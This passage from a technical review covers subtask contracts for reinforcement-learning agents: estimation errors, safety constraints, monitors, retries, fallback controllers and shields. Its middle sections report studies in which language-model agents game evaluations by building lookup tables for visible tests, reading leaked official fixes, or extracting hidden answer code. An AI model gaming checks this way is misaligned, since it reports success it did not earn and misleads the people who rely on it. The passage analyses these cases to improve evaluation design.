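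The first two rows differ only in the number of lives, yet the overestimate grows from a factor of 1.8 to 43. A timeout costs the agent a life, so extra lives probably let slow runs continue, and the learned model does not seem to account for this. The model also assumes that an agent's starting state depends only on the room and the door, but the number of lives left depends on everything that happened earlier.

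The method does solve tasks that a single policy can't. In the nine-room grid, a standard deep reinforcement learning agent struggled to learn the whole task, even with three lives, a longer time limit and extra rewards for approaching the goal.

### Errors that more test runs don't reduce

The bound of $e$ per subtask holds wherever the errors come from, but the source determines what a designer can do about them.

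Sampling error comes from the limited number of test runs and shrinks with the square root of that number. For a policy with a true success probability of 0.99, the typical error is 0.006 after 300 runs and 0.0006 after 30,000. Errors from separate tests partly cancel. On a route of five such policies, each tested 300 times, the typical error in the route's success probability is 0.012. If all five estimates were too high by the typical amount, the model would overstate that probability by 0.028.

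Model error is a difference between the tested system and the deployed one. Suppose a simulator makes every room slightly too easy, so that policies with a real success probability of 0.98 score 0.99. The route's estimated success probability is then 0.047 too high, whether each policy is run 300 times or 30,000. More runs only narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong value. These errors also don't cancel across rooms, because the same simulator produced them all.

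An environment can also change after testing. If the chance of a failed action rises from 10% to 15%, the probabilities of the next state shift by up to 0.05 at every step. Applied step by step, the bound allows a loss of 0.05 each time, which adds up to 1 over a 20-step crossing and leaves no guarantee. The real loss is probably much smaller, because most failed actions only delay the agent a little. A designer who expects such a change can run the tests at 15%. In the grid labyrinth, where the transition probabilities are known, robust value iteration on the 1,600 states could give a guarantee that holds for the whole range from 10% to 15%.

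Ranges can't cover an outcome that is missing from the model. In the sim-to-real experiment of Neary, Ellis and colleagues, a barricade in a ground robot's path reduced one subtask's success rate to 0, a value that no confidence interval from the earlier tests would have included.

Testers can detect model error by comparing the prediction with runs of the assembled system in its real environment. Distinguishing a real success probability of 0.904 from a predicted 0.951 takes roughly 165 runs, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the labyrinth, the predicted and measured success rates matched closely, but Neary and colleagues measured both in the same simulator, so the match can't reveal errors in the simulator.

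A designer can also leave a margin for changes that no test has covered, but even a small margin can require many more test runs. For a five-subtask route with a target of 0.95, each policy needs a success probability of 0.9898. If that probability might be 0.01 lower in operation than in testing, the requirement in testing rises to 0.9998, and certifying it takes about 14,500 runs per policy without a failure. If the drop might be 0.011, even a policy that never fails in testing isn't good enough.

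## Can a policy meet its contract and still defeat the purpose of the task?

Better estimates don't help if the contract leaves out something the designer cares about. A subtask contract covers only the start, the end, the deadline and the success probability. A policy that crosses a room on time with the required probability satisfies the contract even if it breaks the furniture.

A policy can meet its contract and still cause harm before it reaches the exit. It can also damage something that a later subtask needs but no entry condition covers, or pass the exit test without achieving the intended result.

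### Gaming the reward and gaming the contract

In the ball version of the labyrinth, the agent could escape the per-step penalty for distance from the exit by rolling into the lava, which ends the attempt. Neary and colleagues added a lava penalty to keep the agent from learning to do this.

Suppose the agent loses 0.01 points per step for each metre between it and its target, and gets 1 point for arriving (the 0.01 and the distances are invented). A 60-step crossing at an average distance of 3 m scores $-1.8 + 1 = -0.8$. Rolling into the lava after 10 steps at 4 m scores $-0.4$, so without a lava penalty it scores higher than crossing. A penalty of 1 lowers the lava score to $-1.4$, which makes crossing better. But a 90-step crossing at the same average distance scores $-1.7$, which is again worse than rolling into the lava.

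A policy that learned this trick would game the reward but fail the contract, because its success rate would be 0. Gaming the reward wastes training steps but can't produce a false guarantee. Gaming the contract is worse, because the policy then counts as a success in the tests, the high-level model and Theorem 1.

### Harm on the way to the exit

Many kinds of harm, unlike touching lava, do not end the attempt. A warehouse robot may reach the exit sooner by driving over fragile goods than by going around them, and training with discounted rewards favours the quicker route.

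The designer can add a set of allowed states $K_c$ to the contract and require

$$\mathbb{P}^s(\text{reach } \mathcal{F}_c \text{ within } T_c \text{ steps without leaving } K_c \mid \pi_c) \geq p_c \quad \text{for every } s \in \mathcal{I}_c.$$

The "ensuring" clause of SpectRL expresses the same kind of condition. If leaving $K_c$ counts as a failure, just as touching lava does, Theorem 1 needs no new proof, and its bound applies to the probability of reaching the target without leaving any subtask's allowed set. The tester has to check every state in a run instead of only the last, but needs no extra runs.

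This contract doesn't distinguish between a timeout and broken goods. If the required success probability is 0.99, up to 1% of runs may fail in either way. A designer who tolerates timeouts but not breakage can set a separate limit $h_c$ on the probability of harm in each subtask. The total probability of harm along a route is then at most the sum of its $h_c$.

Certifying such limits can take many runs. If the probability of harm must stay below 0.1% on a route of five subtasks, an equal split allows 0.02% for each. At 95% confidence, each subtask then needs about 15,000 runs without harm, compared with 293 to certify its share of a 0.95 success probability. A joint test of all five needs about 3,000 runs of each.

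### Budgets for costs that add up

Some costs, such as battery use, wear, or bumps against a wall, matter only in total. For these, a designer can give each subtask a budget $b_c$. Neary and colleagues don't use cost budgets, but their time limit works like one, with steps as the cost.

With a hard budget, an attempt fails as soon as its cost exceeds $b_c$. Theorem 1 covers this case too. The total cost of a run along the route cannot exceed the sum of the budgets, apart from any overshoot in the step that ends an attempt. The designer can divide the total unevenly. For example, if a robot may bump into walls 12 times over three rooms, a narrow room could get 8 bumps and the other two could get 2 each.

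An average budget instead requires the expected cost to be at most $b_c$ from every entry state. On a route that uses each subtask once,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{total cost}] \leq \sum_{c \text{ on the route}} b_c.$$

Weighting each budget by $x(\tilde{s}, c)$, the expected number of starts in the high-level model, could tighten this sum, but it can underestimate the cost. A policy that beats its required probability causes later subtasks to start more often than the model predicts. For example, if the first subtask has a required probability of 0.5 and the second costs 10 per start, the model gives an expected cost of 5 for the second. If the first policy succeeds 90% of the time, the expected cost is 9. Setting every success probability to 1 when calculating the starts avoids this error. The same applies to a cap on the expected number of steps.

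An average cost budget is weak by itself because a policy can stay within it by failing early, which stops costs from accumulating, as when the ball rolls into the lava. The success requirement limits this but doesn't rule it out. If the required probability is 0.9, a policy can still fail early in the tenth of its runs that would otherwise have the highest costs.

### Damage that the next entry conditions don't mention

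In Four Buttons, one of Klukas and Neary's test games, pressing red before yellow makes the task impossible to complete. Suppose the contract for pressing yellow requires only that the agent end up on the yellow button. If stepping on a button presses it, an agent that crosses the red button on its way satisfies the contract but can no longer complete the task.

The team's automaton can't include a "task ruined" stage, because Klukas and Neary's decomposition theorem requires every stage to have a path to the end. The designer can instead put the rule in the labelling function, so that "yellow pressed" counts only if red was not pressed first. A run that crosses the red button first then fails its contract. Klukas and Neary's trained teams learned to avoid pressing red early, but a contract that checks only for the yellow press wouldn't require them to.

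Testing can miss such damage. Suppose a route crosses five rooms, each with a contract that mentions only position and speed, and the first policy accelerates in long bursts that nearly drain the battery. If every test run starts with a full battery, all five policies may pass with a success rate of 0.99. The high-level model then predicts a success probability of 0.99^5 ≈ 0.951 for the route, but the robot runs out of power in the second room.

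An entry set defined only by position and speed includes states with an empty battery. The second policy can't succeed from those states, so it breaks its contract and Theorem 1 still holds. The tester didn't catch this because no test started from those states.

The designer can fix this by adding requirements to the entry condition, such as the speed limit in the ball version. For the battery, the designer can limit each room to 15% of a full charge and require enough charge at each entry for that room and those after it, which means 75% at the first room, 60% at the second, and so on down to 15% at the fifth.

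The budget also makes the policies reusable. The limit of 15% per room is the same wherever the room is placed, but the charge required at entry depends on how many rooms follow. If a tester has checked a policy starting from every charge of 15% or more, only the entry requirements change in a new labyrinth.

This works only for quantities that the state records. If the simulator doesn't model the battery, no entry condition can mention it.

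### Passing the exit test without the intended result

In the labyrinth, the exit test checks the agent's position, and the designer wants the agent to be at the exit. In many other tasks, the test checks only a proxy for the result the designer wants, like the "grasped" flag that stays true after the robot drops the object.

Software provides clear examples, because programmers often judge a program by whether it passes a set of tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, and the researchers then ran hidden tests that combined those features.

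An agent assigned to write a compiler instead compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. Similarly, a training loop that keeps whichever policy scores best on a flawed exit test would keep one that exploits the test if it outscored one that did the subtask.

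Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the parts worked separately but not together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows worked on a single table but failed on the output of a join, which combines two tables. This resembles a subtask that starts from a state its tests didn't cover, so the problem is more with the entry condition than the exit test. Zhao and colleagues count any gap between the visible and hidden test scores as "reward hacking", so their measure also includes ordinary failures to build a working system.

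Adding visible tests of combined features narrowed the gap between visible and hidden scores from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

### How often language-model agents exploit an end check

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 runs that had passed one of five benchmarks. They call a pass "unearned" if it doesn't reflect the ability the task is meant to measure. They call it a violation only if the record shows a concrete way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade.

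On SWE-Bench Pro, where agents fix problems in existing software, the violation rate rose sharply across model generations and then fell. A task counts toward this rate if any of the model's passing attempts was a violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

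Many of the violations involved looking up the official fix in the project's version history, which the benchmark had left accessible. The fall in violations among the latest models might reflect better behaviour, but Luo and colleagues don't attribute it to better alignment because they didn't equalise access to the version history or the internet. Violation rates depend heavily on opportunity. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, Fable 5's rate was only 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 13%.

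How evaluators treat such runs can change a measurement completely. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

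| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The model behaved the same way in all three rows, so an estimated success rate means little until the tester decides what counts as success.

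Other studies describe more ways that checking only the final result can mislead. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists shortcuts in coding tasks, including changing the tests and writing code that works only for the visible ones. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) looks at harm done during the task. It checks whether agents complied with policies and based their statements on observed data, and calls tasks completed through violations "corrupt successes". OpenAI reported that, in coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, although the absolute rates were low.

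These results don't carry over directly to small learned policies. A policy with three moves in a grid can exploit only what those moves can reach, while a coding agent can search files, run programs and sometimes use the internet. The same weak exit test is therefore riskier when the agent has more options.

### Closing one route can leave another open

Repairing an exit test takes more than blocking a known shortcut. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues removed the protected material from the version history, and the recorded shortcut no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere in the system. They found this leak only by letting agents try the task again, when an agent read the copy in one of seven new attempts.

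In another task, agents had to reconstruct a robot's description from its parts, and three models had passed by downloading an existing description. After Luo and colleagues blocked internet access, only one of nine new attempts passed. The old passes therefore gave almost no information about whether the models could do the work. The equivalent step for a subtask contract is to retrain and retest the policy whenever the exit test changes, because an estimate from the old test no longer applies.

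### Can any list of conditions capture the intention?

One objection to contracts is that no finite list of conditions can capture what a designer wants. This is true of lists of examples, because a large enough lookup table can pass any finite set of compiler tests. Zhao and colleagues accept that their hidden tests also can't prove that a program is correct.

The objection is weaker for conditions on states. A condition such as "never leave this set" covers every possible run, including ones nobody foresaw. It still fails if the designer forgets a variable or the state doesn't record it, as with the battery.

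Writing a contract down only partly exposes its omissions. A reader can see that an entry condition covers only position and speed, but has to think of the battery to notice that it is missing. SWE-Bench Pro's pass condition was explicit, but agents could still access the official fixes.

A contract is more useful after someone has found the problem, because the designer can add the missing condition to the subtasks it concerns and retrain or retest only those policies. Tests of the assembled system help find some omissions. If one subtask damages something that a later one needs, the measured success rate falls below the high-level model's prediction. The success rate doesn't fall this way if a policy causes harm that doesn't affect later subtasks, or if the last subtask meets its contract without achieving its purpose.

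Designers can reduce the danger by listing allowed states instead of forbidden ones. If they forget to list a harmless corner as allowed, the policy merely has to avoid it, whereas it may break a fragile object that they forget to list as forbidden. Listing allowed states lowers the success probability, however, and if the allowed set is too small, no policy can meet the contract.

Designers can also test the contract itself. Luo and colleagues describe ImpossibleBench as a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written requirements, so any agent that passes must have exploited the tests. A designer could likewise block every legitimate way through a room and train a policy there. Any success would reveal a flaw in the exit test, but failure wouldn't rule out flaws that this policy couldn't find.

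## What should the system do when a subtask fails in operation?

A contract with a required probability of 0.99 allows one failure in every hundred runs, but the contracts described so far don't specify what a deployed system should do after a failure. In the labyrinth's high-level model, a failure leads to a state with no way out. The team contracts of Klukas and Neary include a rule for choosing the next subtask, but it applies only after a success.

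### Which failures break a contract?

While the system runs, it can check four things:

| What the system observes | Breach or permitted failure? |
|---|---|
| A subtask is about to start, but the state lies outside its entry set | Breach of the contract's assumption |
| The time limit is about to run out | Permitted, if all failures together stay within $1 - p_c$ |
| The agent is about to leave its set of allowed states | Permitted if the contract counts this as an ordinary failure, a breach if it rules it out |
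| The success rate over many runs is below $p_c$ | Breach, if the shortfall is too large to be chance |

The clearest case is a bad handover, where the agent is outside the next subtask's entry set when the previous subtask ends. Composability requires every exit state to be inside that set, so either an exit detector fired too early, something moved the agent, or the deployed system differs from the model. The next policy's guarantee doesn't apply from such a state, so the system should check for this before starting that policy.

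A single timeout does not prove that a contract was violated unless $p_c$ is 1. It is still worth detecting a timeout before it happens, because an agent that can no longer reach the exit in time may be able to turn back.

### A test for a drop in the success rate

Suppose a contract requires a success probability of 0.99. The operator counts failures in blocks of 300 runs and raises an alarm at seven or more. A policy that just meets its contract triggers the alarm in about 3% of blocks. If its success probability has fallen to 0.97, it triggers the alarm in about 80% of blocks. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence would not raise an alarm until there were 25 failures in 300 runs.

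The operator should count only runs that started inside the entry set. Otherwise, the test will count the previous policy's mistakes against the current one. The contract covers every entry state, so a significant shortfall in these runs is a breach, whatever mix of entry states the agent starts from.

Waiting for a full block is slow when something has gone badly wrong. The operator can also use the betting score from the sequential tests in reverse, to detect a fall in the success rate. The score starts at 1, is multiplied by 3 after each failure and by $0.97/0.99 \approx 0.98$ after each success, and is reset to 1 whenever it drops below 1. If the alarm is raised when the score reaches 1,000, false alarms are at least 1,000 runs apart on average. Detecting a drop to 0.97 takes several hundred runs, but a blocked corridor raises the alarm after at most seven failures in a row.

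### What a second attempt is worth

The cheapest response to a failure is to go back and try again. Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and $r$ the probability that the agent gets back into the entry set after a failure. If $q$ is the probability that it succeeds eventually, then

$$q = p + (1-p)\, r\, q, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{p}{1 - (1-p)\,r}.$$

With $p = 0.98$ and $r = 0.8$, this gives $0.98/0.984 \approx 0.996$. Most of the gain comes from the first retry.

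| Attempts allowed | One subtask | Chain of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.904 |
| 2 | 0.9957 | 0.979 |
| Unlimited | 0.9959 | 0.980 |

A designer can also use the gain to relax the contracts. For a 0.95 probability of completing all five subtasks, each policy needs a success probability of 0.990 without retries but only 0.951 with unlimited retries at $r = 0.8$.

If an attempt may take up to 100 steps and the way back up to 50, allowing one retry raises the subtask's time limit from 100 to 250 steps. The average run is hardly longer, because only 1.6% of runs make a second attempt.

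### When a retry is not a fresh start

The formula assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A uniform guarantee justifies this assumption because it holds from every entry state, including those the agent reaches after a failure, but an average success rate does not. In the building whose floor is wet one day in ten, each policy's average is 0.99, so the formula predicts that two attempts will both fail 0.01% of the time. But the first attempt fails only when the floor is wet, and the second then fails 10% of the time, so both actually fail 0.1% of the time.

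Robots controlled by AI models also tend to repeat their mistakes. *RoboARCade* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, grouped retries by the cause of the previous failure. After a precision miss, 9% to 37% of retries succeeded and 46% to 67% were precision misses again, depending on the model and its set-up. No retry succeeded after the robot handled the wrong object, although there were only 5 to 14 such retries per model.

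Some failures also leave nothing to retry. Touching lava ends the attempt, so $r$ covers only what happens after timeouts and other reversible failures. If the contract also limits the probability of an irreversible failure to $h$, and $r$ is the chance of getting back after a reversible one, the formula becomes

$$q = \frac{p}{1 - (1 - p - h)\,r}.$$

This value rises with $p$ and $r$ and falls with $h$, so a designer can get a guaranteed lower bound on it by using lower bounds for $p$ and $r$ and an upper bound for $h$. Suppose half of the 2% of failures end in lava, so $h = 0.01$. The subtask then succeeds with probability 0.988 and the chain of five with probability 0.941, which is below the labyrinth's target.

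The agent must also return to a state in the tested entry set, and being in the right place may not be enough. In the battery example, a robot needs 15% charge to enter the last room. If it fails halfway through and drives back to the door, it may have 7% left, and no test has covered starting with that charge.

The return trip can have its own contract. Its entry set is the set of states in which a reversible failure can leave the agent, its exit set is $\mathcal{I}_c$, and its required probability is $r$. Certifying $r = 0.8$ at 95% confidence takes 14 successful returns in a row. However, a policy that fails 2% of the time needs about 700 runs to produce 14 failures to return from. A simulator that can save and restore states reduces the computation needed.

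In a laboratory trial, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BioAgent*, had a two-armed robot carry out tasks of 20 and 31 steps, such as moving liquids between tubes and plates. Their system checks the preconditions before each step and the outcome after it. If a step fails, the system retries it, restores its preconditions with other skills, or stops the run.

| Task | Complete runs without recovery | With recovery |
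|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 27 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| 31 steps | 20 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

With 50 runs per cell, the gain on the shorter task could be chance, but the two tasks together give moderate evidence that recovery helps. If all steps were equally reliable, the gains would correspond to an $r$ of about 0.33 on the first task and 0.41 on the second, roughly half the 0.8 in the calculation above.

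In the laboratory, too, a robot can't always tell from its own movements whether it can recover from a failure. After a partly completed liquid transfer, the arm may be able to repeat the motion, but the sample would then contain the wrong amount. Zhang and colleagues therefore end the run if the sample no longer meets the protocol.

### Replanning from the state reached

An agent that fails a subtask may still be in a state where another subtask can start. The system can look up which entry sets contain that state and continue with the subtask that has the best chance of reaching the goal from there. For example, if an agent in the labyrinth gives up on the lava route and returns to the start, the high-level model gives the detour a 0.951 probability of reaching the goal.

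*Efficient Recovery Learning using Model Predictive Meta-Reasoning* (2022) describes a recovery procedure for a robot arm that opens doors. After a failure, the robot checks whether the preconditions of any of its normal skills hold. If so, it continues from there. Otherwise, a classifier identifies the type of failure and the robot runs a recovery skill learned for it. The recovery skills clearly outperformed blind execution on five handles, but success dropped to 50% on a full-sized door with a slippery cylindrical handle.

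In the labyrinth, most states are outside every entry set, so the agent usually has to return to an entry set before it can replan. The planner should also take the failures into account. If the policy succeeds 98% of the time, the probability of three timeouts in a row is 0.0008%. After three timeouts, another route is a better choice than a fourth attempt, even if the blocked route still looks better under the old estimates.

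### Backup controllers

Retrying and replanning happen after a failure, but a backup controller can take over before one occurs. The standard design is the *Simplex architecture*, which engineers first used to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). It combines an unverified high-performance controller, a verified simple controller, and a monitor that switches to the simple one when the other's actions may become unsafe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also describes switching back once the system is safe and stable. Engineers call this and similar methods *runtime assurance*.

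*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from crashing into the ground and whose backup is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The monitor has to act early. Checking only the next state isn't enough, because a ball rolling towards lava may still be outside the lava at the next step but already moving too fast to stop.

A backup controller can bring the system back to a stable condition only from certain states. This set of states, called its *region of attraction*, plays the role of an entry set. If engineers can certify only a small region, the monitor has to interrupt the learned controller often. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, address this for mobile robots by switching between several backup controllers and constructing the safe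 region for the current conditions. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults and when they used a controller trained by imitation.

A backup controller usually keeps the agent safe without completing the subtask, so the attempt still counts as a failure. But it can make an irreversible failure reversible. In the example where half of the failures end in lava, a backup that always stopped the agent before it reached the lava, in a state with the same 0.8 chance of return, would raise the chain's success probability from 0.941 back to 0.980.

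This assumes that the monitor interrupts a policy only when the policy would have failed. A needless interruption lowers the success rate of the combined system, so testers should measure each policy with the monitor running.

### What is left when nobody has tested the fallback?

If the fallback starts only after a timeout, the original guarantee of reaching the goal still holds, because the run has already failed and the fallback cannot lower the probability of success. Setting $r = 0$ in the recovery formula gives the 0.904 from Theorem 1.

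If an untested controller takes over after a subtask fails, the bound on the probability of harm may no longer hold, since the controller may do damage that a stopped robot wouldn't. If this happens in up to 2% of attempts at each of five subtasks, the bound rises by up to 10 percentage points.

The guarantee of success also weakens if the monitor interrupts runs that would have succeeded, so an untested fallback can be worse than no fallback. If needless interruptions affect 3% of each subtask's runs and the fallback's success rate is unknown, each subtask's guarantee drops from 0.98 to 0.95 and the chain's from 0.904 to 0.774.

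Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, an early draft, give a general bound for systems in which a gate checks every proposed action and passes control to a fallback if it rejects one:

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{violation}) \leq \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar{\alpha}_t + \eta.$$

Here $\bar{\alpha}_t$ bounds the probability that the gate's set of approved actions at step $t$ contains an unsafe one, and $\eta$ is the risk that remains after the design-time proof that covers the fallback. The bound holds for any learned policy, even an adversarial one. But if nobody has examined the fallback, the only safe value for $\eta$ is 1, and the bound guarantees nothing, however good the gate is.

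One alternative is to check the fallback controller's plans while the system runs. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) describes a way to do this without verifying either the learned controller or the fallback. At each step, the learned controller proposes an action and the fallback extends it into a complete plan, for example to stop at the roadside. A monitor simulates the plan and stores it only if the system would stay safe forever, including after the plan's last command. Otherwise, the system follows the plan it stored earlier.

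The proof is by induction. The system starts with a safe plan and only replaces it with another safe plan, so it always has one to follow, whatever the two controllers do. Safety therefore depends on the monitor, which has to be correct and needs an accurate model of the system. With random disturbances, the monitor has to check every state the system could reach, which took about 2 milliseconds for seven simulated robots.

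Mehmood and colleagues tested the method on simulated F-16s that used neural networks for collision avoidance. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor and a required distance of 1,500 feet, the minimum separation was 1,602 feet. In the hardest case, with 15 aircraft, it was 1,500.5 feet. These results concern only safety. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy the theorem, but it would leave the aircraft circling indefinitely.

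A similar idea applies to learned certificates, such as the functions that CLAPS uses to prove its bounds. A filter built on an unverified certificate has no correctness guarantee, so *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies the certificate during operation, for a limited number of steps ahead.

Designers should also avoid making the fallback a near copy of the policy it replaces. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicated components share design faults, which are common in learned components. For example, two policies trained in a simulator that overstates grip would both fail on gravel, probably at the same moment.

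### Filters that block single actions

A *shield* intervenes at a smaller scale. At each step, it removes unsafe actions from the policy's options or replaces them, and otherwise leaves the policy in control. Designers usually compute the shield from a model of which next states are possible, and it can work during both training and operation.

A shield that allows only actions that are certain to be safe can be very restrictive. In the labyrinth, any action may fail and produce the result of another, so an agent facing adjacent lava could touch it whichever action the agent chooses. The shield would have to keep the agent out of every such position, which might leave no way through a narrow room.

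Shields are harder to design when several agents act at once. Suppose each of two agents chooses 0 or 1, and only the combination of two 1s is unsafe. If each agent's shield has to guarantee safety whatever the other agent does, it must restrict its agent to 0. The shields then prevent the first agent from choosing 1 while the second chooses 0, even if that is the best outcome for the team.

Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with promises. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first may choose 1. Their method works as follows:

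1. A program lists combinations of promises, one per agent, written in temporal logic. It keeps only combinations that together imply the team's safety rule.
2. It turns each promise into a small automaton that detects when an agent has broken it, and tracks all the automata alongside the environment.
3. Starting with all states, it deletes those in which some agent has broken a promise. It also deletes those from which no choice of allowed actions for each agent keeps every possible next state in the remaining set. It repeats this until nothing changes.
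4. If the start state remains, the combination is certified, and each agent gets its own list of allowed actions.

The agents' promises depend on each other, which could make the reasoning circular, but it is sound because the program checks them all together. If the agents start in the remaining set and use only allowed actions, every later state is also in the set, so they never break a promise. During training, a selection rule tries the certified combinations and favours those with the highest team reward, switching only between episodes.

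In the game Pressure Plate, two agents stand on plates that hold doors open while a third runs to the goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Shields without promises keep the runner out of the doorways, because a teammate might step off a plate. If the teammates promise to stay on their plates, the runner can go through.

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning methods in six games, with three runs of a million steps each. In three games, independent shields for the team's safety rule don't exist. In the other three, shields with promises earned more reward than independent ones and approached the reward of a single shielded learner that controls all the agents. The search certified between 16 and 390 combinations in five of the games. In Pressure Plate it considered two and certified one, so that game is evidence that a promise helps, but not that searching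 for one does.

Unlike subtask contracts, these contracts have no deadline or required probability. They rule out events completely, which requires a finite model that includes every possible next state. Adalat and colleagues leave probabilistic promises to future work. The guarantee no longer holds if an agent breaks its promise, for example because a motor fault moves it off its plate, so a deployed team would still need a monitor.

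### Retraining after a failure on a real robot

When the success rate has dropped permanently, the remaining option is to change the policy. Neary and colleagues did this in a 2023 trial with a Warthog, an unmanned ground vehicle that had to reach a goal on the other side of a building with probability at least 0.95. Their ten subtasks let the robot pass the building on either side. Each subtask could start within 3 metres and 0.5 radians of a set position and heading, and ended within 1 metre and 0.4 radians of the next position and heading.

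They trained each policy for a million steps in a fast simulator that modelled the robot's physics and gave it its exact position. A slower simulator ran the robot's complete software, with noisy position estimates and delays between components. It couldn't run faster than real time, so they used it only for testing.

In 100 test runs per policy, five of the six policies on the first route met their requirements. The other scored 0.90 against a required 0.95, and further training raised its score to 1.00. That 0.95 requirement looks like an error, because the published requirements multiply to only 0.90 if the route uses all six policies. The final estimates multiply to 0.951, just above the target.

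After a barricade blocked this route, the program reused two of the six policies and trained four new ones for the other side of the building. The new route succeeded in five out of five runs in the slower simulator, then failed on the real robot. The policy for subtask 8 never reached the heading that its exit condition required, probably because the simulators didn't reproduce turning on loose gravel. Five successes in five runs show only that the success probability is at least 0.55, at 95% confidence. More simulated runs wouldn't have helped, because the simulator contained the error.

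Neary and colleagues changed the headings in subtask 8's entry and exit conditions so that the robot could turn less sharply. They write in their introduction that they retrained only the policy responsible for the failure, but their detailed account lists three retrained policies. Changing subtask 8's entry condition also changed subtask 7's exit condition, and changing subtask 8's exit condition also changed subtask 9's entry condition. They left the other three policies on the route unchanged.

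The paper reports that the new combination consistently completed the task on the robot, but doesn't give the number of runs. The trial is good evidence that dividing a task into subtasks makes a failure easy to locate and repair. It doesn't establish a success probability of 0.95 on the robot, which would take 59 complete runs without a failure.
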